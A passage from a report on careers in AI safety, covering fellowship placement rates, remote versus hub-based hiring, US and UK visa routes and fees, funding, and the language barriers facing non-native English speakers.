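The programmes report high placement rates. MATS said in 2025 that 80% of alumni who graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security, with more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. A year later, it reported 75% for alumni who graduated before 2026. Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Anthropic says over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer.

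These percentages don't measure the same thing. Anthropic's figure is for offers, and its fellows have also gone on to safety work at other organisations. MATS's reasonable but broad definition includes security work and people who have started their own organisations. The fall from 80% to 75% may just mean that the 2025 graduates had had less time to find work, or it could be an early sign that the job market is getting more crowded. MATS hasn't published the yearly figures needed to tell which.

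None of the programmes reports how many alumni it failed to trace, or whether it counted them as having left the field. All of them also picked people who were likely to do well anyway, so the percentages can't show how much difference a fellowship made.

Working with a mentor during a fellowship can lead to a job. Michael Chen worked with METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, during his Astra fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt, whose Astra mentor was Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, now runs a team at Redwood and mentors Astra fellows. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and the scenario they started there became AI 2027. In each case, the fellow had a chance to show a future colleague what they could do. These accounts come from Constellation's own publicity, but they describe specific events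 that the people involved would know about.

An alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 gives some idea of how common this is. MATS had about 450 alumni at the time, and 123 replied, so it reached a little over a quarter of them. The selection analysis has the results in a part called *Where do MATS alumni go?*

| What alumni said MATS had given them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
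| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

According to the summary under this table, connections and stronger CVs dominated and alumni mentioned skills less often, but skills come first in the table. CVs, connections and references, which are all ways of convincing employers, together received 75 mentions against 32 for skills. However, the 126 answers outnumber the respondents, so some people gave several, and the table doesn't show how many mentioned only one.

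The survey was voluntary, and people who had good careers and liked MATS were probably more likely to reply. Its data on employers is also unreliable. For one cohort, 94% of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a leading AI company, which is hard to believe even if some jobs count as both. The table of benefits looks more plausible, but it only records what alumni think helped them. Someone might credit their skills for a job they got because the employer trusted their mentor.

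An older retrospective from MATS, on its winter 2023–24 programme, is consistent with the table. Fewer than half of fellows (38%) chose mentorship as the programme's most valuable element. Mentors, who do some of the hiring for AI safety teams, predicted that 41% of the fellows they assessed could get a job offer from such a team within a year.

### A fellowship for generalists

Nearly all of these places are for researchers. Kairos and Constellation counted only about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows in 2026. They said that adverts for research jobs often attract dozens of qualified people, while those for jobs such as programme manager or recruiter often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the core requirements. These include real knowledge of AI safety, which is difficult to get from outside. Both organisations had a reason to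 stress the problem because they were announcing a programme to fix it, but they also run hiring rounds themselves and had spoken to about 30 senior people at other organisations.

The Generator Residency brought 27 people to Constellation in the summer of 2026. Residents spent the first weeks meeting people and proposing projects, then carried out a project with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, the residents organised workshops, trained new managers and worked for the heads of organisations.

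Eliana Du found her role after hearing Nicole Ross of Constellation give a short talk there. She liked Ross's advice and spent the summer as her chief of staff. Andrew Wei worked on recruitment at METR. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation, and spent more time on recruiting than on anything else. Someone in another city could have done much of this work remotely, but would have been less likely to hear the talk.

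One of the projects, Talent Commons, might eventually make such meetings less important. Bryan Sukidi has been building it as a directory where organisations share data on their applicants and participants, with those people's consent, so that employers elsewhere can search it. MATS, Constellation and Kairos are helping to test it. At present, this information moves through personal referrals and spreadsheets that staff send one another. With the directory, an employer could find an applicant who narrowly missed a place at MATS without knowing anyone who had interviewed them, though it would only list people who had already applied somewhere.

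Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within 12 months of the programme's end. The programme finished on 28 August 2026, so the first results aren't due until the summer of 2027.

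## How do the job prospects of remote workers compare with those of people in a hub?

Most AI safety employers will interview applicants who live far away, but far fewer will let them work from where they live. Someone in Warsaw can apply for nearly every advertised job if they are willing and legally able to move, but for many fewer if they have to stay, perhaps to look after a parent.

Among people who live outside the hubs, experienced researchers and engineers who need little supervision have the best job prospects. Beginners and generalists have fewer options, and most government policy jobs require people to live near a capital. No employer appears to have published how often it hires remote applicants compared with local ones, so the evidence comes from job adverts, small surveys and personal accounts.

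### What employers require

Most of Anthropic's staff live in the Bay Area and come to the office regularly, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Some live further away and come in for one week a month. In its job adverts, Anthropic expects all staff to spend at least 25% of their time in one of its offices, and more for some roles. At the $500 return fare assumed earlier for a trip to Berkeley, twelve visits a year would cost $6,000 plus lodging. That's not much for someone in a job that pays $290,000 to $365,000, the salary range in one of these adverts, but a parent of small children may not be able to be away for a week every month.

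Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, discussed an earlier version of the rule in undated forum comments. He said Anthropic slightly preferred people who could be in San Francisco full-time, but would easily set that preference aside for a promising candidate. He acknowledged that the rule "certainly loses us some talent", but said the company thought the benefits to its culture were worth it. He also said most of the difficulty with remote staff came from time zones, and that Anthropic might do better to specify those instead. If he's right, it would be much easier to work remotely with an engineer in Vancouver, which shares San Francisco's time zone, than with one in Warsaw.

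OpenAI asks for more office time. Its *Researcher, Alignment Science* job is based in San Francisco, with three days a week in the office and help with relocation, but OpenAI is also open to "exceptional remote candidates" who can work independently. It expects the same three days from a safety programme manager.

Several of the Berkeley nonprofits are stricter about location for generalists than for researchers. METR (2026) has a standing job advert, first posted in January 2023 and still listed in June 2026. For technical jobs, METR "fairly strongly" prefers people who can come to its office at Constellation, but it does not rule out remote work. For operations jobs, it expects to consider only people who can relocate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would prefer full-time work in its Berkeley office but will discuss remote or part-time arrangements. Redwood Research, which has shared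 that office with METR and ARC, has its jobs on the US West Coast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, shares a building with LISA in London. Its 2025 job advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* describes an in-person job, with partly remote work only "in rare situations". By August 2026, Apollo also had an office in San Francisco, and its advert *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* offers a choice of the two cities with some working from home, but not a fully remote job.

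### Interviews, work trials and referrals

Where applicants live matters least during the interviews. Anthropic holds all of its interviews by video and schedules them around applicants' time zones. It advises people to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV, all of which they can produce anywhere. It says about half of its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning, but doesn't say how many of its staff came through a colleague's recommendation.

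Some nonprofits also want to watch candidates work. METR's last stage is usually an in-person trial of about two days, according to its *Careers* page. METR pays for the trial and reimburses travel and lodging, subject to visa rules. ARC's theoretical researchers do a three-hour test at home, then a phone call, then a full day at the office. FAR.AI asks for a paid trial of one to two weeks, but will look for another way to assess people who can't spare the time.

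A work trial probably helps applicants without contacts more than those with them, because the employer can judge their work directly instead of relying on a referee. As part of its trial, METR also pays for remote candidates to spend two days at Constellation. But few applicants get that far, and a recommendation is most useful earlier, when an employer is choosing which of several hundred CVs to read closely.

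Applying without a recommendation can be slow. METR, for example, keeps the forms submitted through its standing advert as a roster that staff look through occasionally. It doesn't expect to reply unless it sees a possible fit, and it may get in touch as much as a year later. It tells people who want a job now to apply for a specific opening. Somebody who eats lunch in the same building can tell METR's staff they are looking for work.

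### How the type of job changes things

Researchers with a track record have room to negotiate remote work. In its advert, OpenAI asks even San Francisco researchers not to need close day-to-day guidance, and it sets a higher bar for remote ones. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and found that they also prefer independent researchers. Beginners need more guidance, and distance makes it harder to give, because a manager can't glance at their screen or notice that they have been stuck for days.

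Engineers can find well-paid AI safety jobs both in the hubs and remotely. In March 2026, METR advertised for an engineer with at least eight years' experience to run its cloud systems on site in Berkeley, with a salary of about $286,000 to $429,000. In 2025, Epoch AI advertised a fully remote job, *Engineering Lead, Benchmarking*, with a salary of $200,000 to $300,000. The jobs are too different to compare their pay fairly, but the lower salary would probably buy more in a city cheaper than Berkeley.

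Many people who work on American policy need to live in or near Washington, and many who work on European Union policy need to be in or near Brussels. Some public jobs also require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree. Britain's AISI generally expects staff to spend 40% to 60% of their time in the office or another agreed workplace. One AISI advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, required people to live in the UK and work from the London office at least three days a week. Elsewhere, AISI says staff can use government offices in six other cities, including Edinburgh, Cardiff and Bristol, so applicants outside London may need to ask which rule applies to the job they want.

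Policy work inside a company can be more flexible. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) lists San Francisco, New York, Washington and "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)" as locations, although another field in the same listing describes the job as on-site.

A 2026 review of hiring in the field concluded that personal connections are generalists' most promising way in. The reviewer argued that newcomers usually prove themselves through fellowships, but most fellowships select for research skills, so generalists have few other ways to show that they understand AI safety. The reviewer had been in the field for only four months, and some of the evidence was anecdotal. But the argument fits what Kairos and Constellation found when hiring, as well as the reviewer's own experience. A place on Astra's fieldbuilding track had brought the reviewer to the Bay Area for six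 months of full-time work with a mentor, and they couldn't imagine becoming a fieldbuilder (someone who recruits, trains and connects people in the field) without something similar.

The problem is worst in jobs that need knowledge of the field, such as running a fellowship. The review found that organisations can usually recruit finance and legal staff from outside the field. A remote accountant may therefore have better prospects than a remote programme manager, even if the programme manager has read far more about AI safety.

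### Employers that hire remotely

An engineer looking for remote alignment jobs, probably in 2022, found very few. In the LessWrong question *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely*, the engineer ruled out Lightcone and Redwood because they didn't seem to hire remotely, and MIRI and ARC because they weren't hiring engineers. One remaining possibility was a new organisation, the Fund for Alignment Research (now FAR.AI).

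FAR.AI has grown to more than 30 staff since then and still hires remotely. Its advert *Research Scientist* offers $120,000 to $190,000, depending on experience and location, to people in most countries who can overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours. In summer, that could mean working 5 to 7 p.m. in London, 9:30 to 11:30 p.m. in Bangalore, or 8 to 10 a.m. the next day in Sydney. FAR.AI hires staff outside the US through a local company that acts as their legal employer. It also advertised a generalist job, *Digital Media Manager*, to remote applicants worldwide, which pays $95,000 to $145,000 and requires a three-hour overlap.

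Epoch AI's *Expression of Interest* describes the organisation as fully remote and able to hire in many countries, and covers designers and editors as well as engineers and data analysts. Epoch welcomes part-time applicants for most roles but strongly prefers full-time ones. Its *Researcher, Consultations* offers three staff retreats a year and access to either offices in Berkeley or a similar coworking space near the employee's home.

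Apart Research runs research programmes for people around the world. 80,000 Hours' *Apart Research* listed it as having 21 to 50 employees and four open roles, all remote and global. The 80,000 Hours directory described earlier also listed only remote work at the Institute for Law & AI and the Safe AI Forum. Other employers allow remote work for part of the year. MATS's *Research Manager*, for example, offers it between cohorts, when there are no fellows in the office to look after.

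Employers that hire remotely are a real but small alternative to moving. They can recruit from most of the world, so they probably get more applicants for each job than an employer that requires staff to work in Berkeley, which may make the competition harder.

### Remote programmes

Newcomers can get some training and supervision without leaving home. Four programmes offer this in rather different ways.

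SPAR offers the closest equivalent to MATS mentorship. Mentors propose projects, choose from the applicants, and meet their small teams regularly by video for about three months. Participants work part-time, so they can keep a job or stay at university. SPAR is also easier to get into, with an acceptance rate roughly three times that of MATS.

AI Safety Camp began in 2018 with in-person camps and now runs mainly online. It relies more on participants to lead projects. Some people apply with a project they want to lead, and others apply to join their team for a few months of part-time work. This makes the camp a good place to finish a first project or try leading one. But a team leader may have only a little more experience than the rest of the team, so their reference may mean less to an employer than one from a senior researcher.

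Apart Research runs weekend research competitions that people can join online, then helps some of the teams develop their results into papers. A weekend is too short for anyone to get to know a participant well, so the paper matters more for job prospects. An employer can read it without having met the participant.

BlueDot Impact's courses provide the least individual supervision. Participants read set material and discuss it by video in small groups with a facilitator. They learn the field's vocabulary and arguments, which would help them answer the MATS question on AI risks. They can later facilitate a course themselves, which gives BlueDot's staff a reason to know them and can help with a grant application.

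Remote programmes can be cheap to run. Kairos, which runs SPAR, had only three employees until the spring of 2026. It is much less clear how well their alumni do. None of the four programmes appears to have a placement rate that can be fairly compared with the 80% MATS reported for its pre-2025 alumni. The 2026 review gives, with caution, figures of around 80% for several fellowships combined, and suggests that short or remote programmes probably do worse. If they do, it could be because they admit people at an earlier stage, some of whom are still finding out whether they like the work.

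For job seekers, the main benefit of SPAR may be a reference from a mentor at an AI safety organisation. Applicants with this kind of reference had better results in the MATS selection figures.

### What happened when MATS fellows went home

The best chance so far to compare the two groups directly came in 2024, when MATS let 36 fellows continue their research from April to July, after its main programme. About 16 worked at LISA in London, 4 at FAR.Labs in Berkeley and 16 remotely. They had all come through the same programme, so the remote and hub fellows were more alike than remote workers and Berkeley residents are in general.

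MATS didn't report the fellows' results by location, so remote fellows could have done better or worse than the others. It surveyed or interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows about five months after the extension. Of those, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work and 17% (three people) had no job. Three-quarters of the fellows had published their research in some form, including blog posts and code.

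A breakdown by location wouldn't have shown whether working remotely affects job prospects, because the groups were small and differed in other ways. Even if MATS had traced all 16 people in London and all 16 remote fellows, the share working full-time on AI safety would have had to differ by about 34 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Remote fellows mostly cited visa problems or personal reasons for their choice, and a visa problem can make it harder to get a job wherever someone does their research.

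The remote fellows were also unusually well connected. Each had already completed the ten-week main programme, been endorsed by a mentor and won separate funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Some also had access to FAR.Labs or Constellation. If they had done as well as the London group, that would have been encouraging for people who leave a hub after making contacts there, but weak evidence about people who have never been to one.

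MATS's evidence about location came from its surveys. In London, the figures for office use are consistent with a group of 12 people, of whom 7 worked from LISA regularly, 3 came less often and 2 hardly came at all, despite having signed up for a desk. Some fellows felt more isolated during the extension than in the main programme, and their suggestions included group discussions for remote fellows. Alumni advised anyone planning to work remotely to choose the place carefully and at least visit London or Berkeley.

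Location also worried people thinking about their next job. Between 30% and 50% of the 16 who answered a survey near the end raised visas or geography. Their concerns included a shortage of jobs outside the Bay Area and a shortage of research communities and remote work in countries such as India. Most of the 16 worked at LISA, so even people who had reached a hub worried about location.

### The two groups side by side

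In the table, "measured" means counted from records or listings, "self-reported" means taken from employers' descriptions of their own rules or from survey answers, and "anecdotal" means based on the experience of one or a few people.

| | In a hub | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Employers featured by 80,000 Hours | 30 of 45 list the US West Coast or the UK (measured) | 16 of 45 offer remote work worldwide (measured) |
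| Research jobs | The normal arrangement at Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Apollo (self-reported) | Normal at FAR.AI, possible for some candidates at OpenAI, METR and ARC (self-reported) |
| Operations and other generalist jobs | METR requires people to relocate (self-reported) | FAR.AI and Epoch AI have advertised some (self-reported) |
| Finding out about jobs | Astra fellows found jobs with people they had worked with (anecdotal) | MATS alumni found its Slack useful for job leads (self-reported) |
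| Working conditions in the MATS extension | 7 of 12 in London used the office regularly (self-reported) | Some fellows wanted more contact with others (anecdotal) |
| Chance that an application succeeds | Unknown | Unknown |

Employers could fill in the last row from their own records. They would need to note where each applicant lived and whether they were willing to move, because an applicant in Nairobi who would move to Berkeley is competing for different jobs from one who wouldn't.

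### Can visits replace moving?

A visit gives a remote worker some of the contacts that residents have, without paying a year's rent. The cheapest kind of visit is to a conference. At Effective Altruism Global, a series run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, attendees can book one-to-one meetings with researchers, funders and employers. Ryan Kidd's 2025 grants for conference travel averaged about $1,300. Effective Altruism Global's organisers ask attendees how many new connections they made, meaning people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour. This is a sensible measure, but attendees answer soon after the event, when they can't yet know whether the favour will lead to a job.

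A community builder who visited Berkeley in 2022 compared a summer there to a year-round conference. Visitors could meet well-known people at offices or dinners, whereas at conferences those people were usually booked up. Running into someone at an office also created some trust, since the visitor had evidently been approved to enter. The community builder heard about many more fellowships, grants and jobs than at home, and thought that talking to people from Berkeley elsewhere would provide less than half the benefit.

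A year later, the visitor added a correction saying they had been overconfident, and had since realised how much their experience depended on their personality, what they did each day and which offices they could use. Other visitors who talked to fewer people, had no good office or disliked the culture got much less out of their visits. The visitor called this "quite a common experience" and thought that perhaps as many people disliked the Bay Area as liked it. Some objected to the gender ratio, and others found the people they met too similar. The visitor also thought London, Oxford and Cambridge were good alternatives in many ways.

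Commenters on the original advice raised other objections. One said it read like a general guide to social climbing, and that learning Berkeley's manners took time away from learning the mathematics needed to understand AI agents. The visitor partly agreed, saying that networking mattered a lot for a community builder, who would otherwise still have been running a reading group of about six people, but less for a technical researcher. Another commenter pointed out that the system shuts out people who have to support a family or are homesick. A third suggested studying the field privately and contacting people when a specific question came up, which anybody can do from home.

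On the other side, one commenter thought a newcomer who knew just one well-connected person could meet a hundred more in a weekend. That seems optimistic for a stranger with no work to show, but more plausible for someone with a SPAR mentor who can make introductions. Jones, the Anthropic engineer, wished he had moved to both London and San Francisco sooner, because access to the money and people there was worth far more than the extra cost of living. He admitted that his view was skewed by his work as a quantitative trader and machine learning researcher, jobs that pay well enough to make the rent bearable.

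Visits probably suit established researchers best. They already have work that other people want to discuss, so a few weeks a year can be enough to keep up their relationships, which is roughly the purpose of Epoch's retreats and Anthropic's one week a month. A beginner may need someone to check their work every week, which SPAR can provide but a visit can't. Combining the two makes sense, because after a few months on a SPAR project, a beginner could use the free month at FAR.Labs to show people their results.

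Someone with only a week of leave could plan it around an Effective Altruism Global conference in London or the Bay Area, and spend the remaining days meeting people at the shared offices there. It helps to contact people well before booking, because a visitor who arrives without meetings may spend much of the week waiting for replies.

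## What do researchers from non-Anglophone countries face?

A researcher planning a week of leave around a conference in London must also be able to enter the country. From April 2026, a French visitor to Britain needed a £20 electronic authorisation, while an Indian visitor, who may well speak better English, needed a £135 visa, according to fees in the University of Manchester's *Global Mobility News Updates*.

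Researchers from non-Anglophone countries (those where English isn't the main language) can face four obstacles: the right to live in a hub, money, the field's language and manners, and distance. People who write about these difficulties often treat the first three as one, but each of the four can exist without the others. A researcher in Sydney is far from a hub but speaks its language, while a Russian speaker with a green card and a room in Berkeley lives in a hub but faces the language obstacle. A Nigerian who grew up speaking English and is finishing a master's degree in London may have trouble only with the visa.

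### Getting into the United States

Fellows usually come on a J-1, the visa for exchange visitors, and need an approved programme to sponsor them. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory near the university, sponsors short-term scholars for up to six months and research scholars for up to five years. Its guide for hosts lists the scholar's own costs as $180 for registration and about $190 for the visa, though those figures may be out of date. The lab warns that getting the visa can take from a week to several months.

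MATS now provides J-1 visas for participants from outside the US, according to its *Frequently asked questions* for the winter 2027 cohort. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for winter 2026, MATS had told foreign fellows to apply for a B-1 business visitor visa, or to use the online waiver form if their country qualified. The form took three days and allowed a stay of up to 90 days, so a German or Japanese fellow could sort out the paperwork in a week, while an Indian or Brazilian one had to wait for a consulate. Everyone now has a sponsor, but fellows from waiver countries probably have to wait for a consulate too.

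MATS planned to send its winter 2027 offers in early to mid-November for a programme starting on 19 January, which leaves nine to eleven weeks. Anyone whose consulate takes "several months" would miss the start.

*MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, offered the London office as a fallback for fellows who couldn't get a US visa, and MATS says it will likely be able to do the same for winter 2027. But MATS gives no visa support for London, so the fallback works for fellows who already have the right to be in Britain and may not help those who would need a visa there too.

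MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments take part for 20 hours a week, but this option is also closed to fellows in the US on a J-1. Depending on who paid for their visit and which country they come from, some J-1 holders must then spend two years in their home country before they can take an H-1B, the main American work visa. Anyone hoping to turn a fellowship into a job in Berkeley may want to ask whether this rule applies to them before accepting.

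A separate rule would have limited most J-1 visitors and foreign students to a fixed period of stay, generally no more than four years. Pabian Law (2026) reports that a federal court blocked it on 14 September 2026, the day before it was due to take effect. The ruling matters much more to someone starting a five-year doctorate than to someone on a 12-week fellowship.

#### The H-1B and its fee

Foreign employees in the US usually need an H-1B visa, and only an employer can petition for one. Companies compete in a lottery for about 85,000 places a year. They register in March for jobs that start in October, so somebody who gets an offer in May may have to wait 17 months to start. Under a December 2025 rule, the lottery favours higher wages. Universities and some nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the limit on places and can hire at any time of year.

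Ordinary H-1B fees are roughly $2,000 to $5,000, according to Pavithran in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. In September 2025, a presidential proclamation added $100,000 to certain new petitions, mainly for workers outside the US. President Trump extended it in September 2026 for another year.

Employers don't currently have to pay the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts threw it out in June 2026, in a case brought by 20 states. At the end of September, a second court, in California, barred the government from enforcing the fee, including under the extension. By late October, officials had begun approving petitions without the payment, though Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* found the approvals uneven. The government has appealed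 both rulings and says it will collect the fee if it wins. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* adds that the California judge objected to how the agencies had made the rule, and the government can try to fix that by starting again.

The Department of Homeland Security's proposal *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual H-1B cap. Unlike the 2025 fee, it would cover foreign students already in the United States. The fee is limited to capped petitions, so it would presumably apply to Anthropic but not to university groups such as CHAI.

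A fee of this size is about a third of a year's pay for the Anthropic job at $290,000 to $365,000, and a company that wants the person badly enough can absorb that. It would almost double the first-year cost of the entry-level programme coordinator job that Constellation advertised at $105,000. Foreign generalists would suffer most, since nonprofits usually have other applicants for generalist jobs who don't need a visa.

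Uncertainty may deter employers even while the courts block the $100,000 H-1B fee. The White House, which wanted visa requests from workers abroad to fall, said they had dropped by nearly 97% since the proclamation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*.

#### The O-1

The O-1 visa has no lottery and no $100,000 fee. It is for people of "extraordinary ability", which means being among the small percentage at the very top of a field. Without a Nobel Prize or similar award, a petition has to meet at least three of the eight criteria listed in Louisiana State University's guide *O-1 Visa Status*: prizes, membership of selective associations, press coverage, judging other people's work, major contributions, publications, a critical role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. The first visa can last three years, with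 extensions of a year at a time.

An AI safety researcher who has several papers and reviews for conferences may already meet two of the criteria. The third is harder to meet, though a well-known employer or collaborator can help. The petition also needs an opinion from a peer group or recognised experts, so researchers with contacts in the field have an advantage there too.

Researchers can't petition for an O-1 visa themselves; an American employer or agent has to file, according to the law-firm guide *O1 Visa Extraordinary Ability*. Someone who works for several clients can qualify through an agent without having one main employer, but an independent researcher living on a grant still has to find somebody willing to file.

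### Getting into Britain

Britain has a visa that suits independent researchers much better. The government's guide, *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, describes it as a route for leaders or potential leaders in research, digital technology or the arts. Holders can work for any employer or for themselves, for up to five years at a time, and may be able to settle permanently after three or five years. Applicants don't need a job offer, a minimum salary or an English test. Unless they have won one of the listed prizes, they need an approved body to endorse their "exceptional talent" or "exceptional promise", as the University of Sheffield's *Global Talent route* puts it.

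The fee is £766, of which £561 is for the endorsement and £205 for the visa. Applicants also have to pay a health surcharge when they apply, usually £1,035 for each year of the visa. A five-year visa therefore costs £5,941 upfront, and a partner would pay the same again. A one-year visa would cost £1,801. People outside Britain usually get a visa decision within three weeks of proving their identity, and those already there within eight. Getting the endorsement takes additional time.

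In September 2026, the government widened the research route by letting over 100 more organisations support applicants, according to Lewis Silkin's *Global Talent Expansion* (2026). They include AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover, so the change was aimed at industry in general. AI safety groups that aren't on the approved list can still help a researcher build the record that an endorsing body looks for, but a grant from an AI safety funder isn't itself an endorsement.

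Most employees use the Skilled Worker visa instead. According to the official guide, *Skilled Worker visa*, in June 2026 the job had to pay at least £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever was higher. Applying from outside Britain cost £819 for up to three years and £1,618 for longer, plus the same health surcharge, so a five-year visa cost £6,793 in total. Applicants usually have to show £1,270 in savings, unless the employer covers their first month. Decisions take the same three or eight weeks. The Home Office's *UK visa fees* (2014) now includes a new fee table dated 8 October 2026, so the fees may have changed.

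A new London nonprofit needs a sponsor licence to hire its first foreign researcher who requires sponsorship. The licence costs a small business or charity £611 and takes about eight weeks to get. There are other charges for each worker, but the licence fee alone is less than 1% of the disputed American fee. Researchers who need sponsorship and have no strong preference between the cities therefore have a good reason to look at London first.

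| Visa | Who has to back the application | Can the holder work independently? | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-1 (US) | An approved exchange programme | Only within the programme | Fellows |
| H-1B (US) | An employer | No | Employees |
| O-1 (US) | An employer or agent | Yes, through an agent | Researchers with a strong record |
| Global Talent (UK) | An endorsing body | Yes | Independent researchers and employees |
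| Skilled Worker (UK) | A licensed employer | Only limited extra work | Employees |

#### A test of English that depends on the passport

Since January 2026, new applicants for the UK's Skilled Worker visa have needed English at level B2 (upper intermediate) instead of B1. Citizens of 17 countries, including the US, Canada, Australia and Jamaica, don't have to prove it, nor do people from the British overseas territories. India, Nigeria, Kenya and Singapore aren't on the list, so an engineer from Bangalore who has always studied and worked in English has to pay for an assessment of her degree or take a test, while a French-speaking Canadian from Quebec with weak English is exempt.

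The B2 English requirement probably stops very few AI safety researchers, since anyone who can get through a job interview in English can pass the test. But it is an example of a government using nationality to judge people's English.

#### What will change

Some UK visa rules will ease in 2027 and others will tighten, according to Travers Smith's *UK Budget 2026* (2026). From the spring, the going rates for Skilled Workers should fall from the median of each occupation's pay to the 25th percentile, but the discount for people with doctorates will end and the government will raise the general salary threshold in line with newer earnings data. The High Potential Individual visa, which lets recent graduates of listed foreign universities come without a job offer, will extend to the top 150 universities. The Graduate visa, which lets foreign students stay on after a British degree, will shrink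 to 18 months for most applications made from January, though graduates of some universities will get two years.

Settling in the UK may take longer. Proposals from November 2025 would have extended the wait to as much as 10 or 15 years for most visa holders, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration Update* (2026). *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government softened some of the harsher parts in early November 2026. One worry for researchers had been that the original plan would assess spouses separately instead of letting couples settle together. The Global Talent route could also change again, since the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government on immigration, published a review of it, *Talent routes review* (2026), on 17 November.

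### What the rules do to people without an employer

An alignment researcher from Canada who was trying to work independently had wanted to move to a hub for several years. He could go to London for two years without a regular job but would then need one to stay, which felt like a gamble. He asked whether a university might sponsor him while he lived on independent grants. When he first asked publicly, the only response was a private message suggesting universities. He was happy enough to stay in Canada and work remotely, so the visa rules may simply have kept him there.

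The other is by a master's student in theoretical computer science at a British university outside London. The student wanted to do a year or two of independent research before a doctorate, but had to choose the next step mainly by what would let them stay in the country. A software job would have brought visa sponsorship but, in the student's view, wasted years. The Graduate visa would have allowed independent research, but people can use it only once, and the student had hoped to save it for after the doctorate. From January, the visa will be shorter for most graduates.

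Both had the right interests but lacked an employer, and the easiest employers to find were outside AI safety. Neither complained about English or about being unable to meet people. The field may lose people to these employers without noticing, because someone who takes a software job is never recorded as a rejected applicant.

Sponsored workers also find it harder to quit. A commenter who once held such a visa described having to find a new job before quitting or leave the country within two weeks. The British government plans to give certain highly skilled workers up to six months to find a new sponsor, starting at some point in 2027. The change would matter a great deal in AI safety, where a newcomer's social life may also centre on their employer.

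### Money

Good fellowships largely solve the money problem for those who get in. The MATS stipend alone is more than a year's salary in many countries. The expensive part comes earlier, when people have to study, build a portfolio and travel on local wages.

Ryan Kidd's travel grants averaged $1,300. A conference trip at that price would take about six weeks' pay for someone earning $1,000 a month, but five days' pay for an American earning $8,000 a month. Applicants who are refused a visa can also lose the cost of the application and any non-refundable bookings.

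Where someone lives can block the money too. BlueDot can't pay a beginner in Moscow, however good the project or the applicant's English.

### What English costs

The best-known measurement of the disadvantages of working in a second language comes from environmental science. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 researchers in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Britain, Japan, Nepal, Nigeria, Spain and Ukraine for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023). They asked how long it took to read and write papers in English and what had happened to the papers the researchers wrote, then compared the answers of native and non-native speakers at similar points in their careers.

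Early-career researchers who weren't native English speakers needed up to 91% more time than native speakers to read a paper and up to 51% more to write one. They reported rejections because of their English about 2.5 times as often, and requests to improve their English about 12.5 times as often. Some avoided attending or speaking at conferences in English.

At the top of that range, if a native speaker takes an hour to read a paper, someone who reads 100 papers in a year would spend 91 extra hours on them. That is more than two working weeks, not counting time spent writing. The extra hours would be harder to find for someone learning the field in the evenings after a full-time job than for a doctoral student.

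The figures could be too high or too low. Respondents estimated their own time, and some may have blamed English for rejections that had other causes. But all of them had published in English, so the survey missed anyone who had given up trying.

It isn't clear how far this applies to AI safety. The researchers answered before ChatGPT existed, and a newcomer can now ask a chatbot to explain a dense paragraph in Portuguese or correct a draft. Much technical work also consists of code and experiments, in machine learning teams where many people speak English as a second language. The reading penalty has probably shrunk, and so has the writing penalty for empirical researchers.

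AI safety depends more on informal English than environmental science does. A newcomer has to follow long forum arguments full of jargon, make an impression in a 250-word personal statement, and keep up with fast conversation at lunch. Nobody has measured how much this disadvantages non-native speakers, but the disadvantage is likely to be greatest in governance, strategy and field-building, where most of the job is writing and talking.

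MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it. It monitors for this and may disqualify people who break the rule. The rule is reasonable, since MATS wants to see how applicants think, but it doesn't mention translation, so someone who drafts an answer in Russian should ask MATS before using a chatbot to translate it into English.

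### A career changer's argument

The fullest account of these problems is a 2026 essay by a Russian speaker who came to AI safety after 15 years as an editor in Russian-language media. The writer had lived in the US for a few years by then, so distance was no longer the main difficulty. The essay describes the usual way into the field as learning the basics, going to events, producing visible work, meeting people, volunteering, and eventually becoming credible enough to get paid. A 22-year-old student at an English-speaking university can do this with some effort, but each step is harder for a 40-year-old with rent, children and a foreign CV.

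The main claim is that researchers from non-Anglophone countries may lack money, recognised credentials, contacts, knowledge of the field's habits and free time all at once, so a programme that removes only one of these barriers may not help at all. A free course doesn't help someone who has no time in the evenings, and a travel grant is of limited use to someone who can't take a week off or doesn't know whom to meet.

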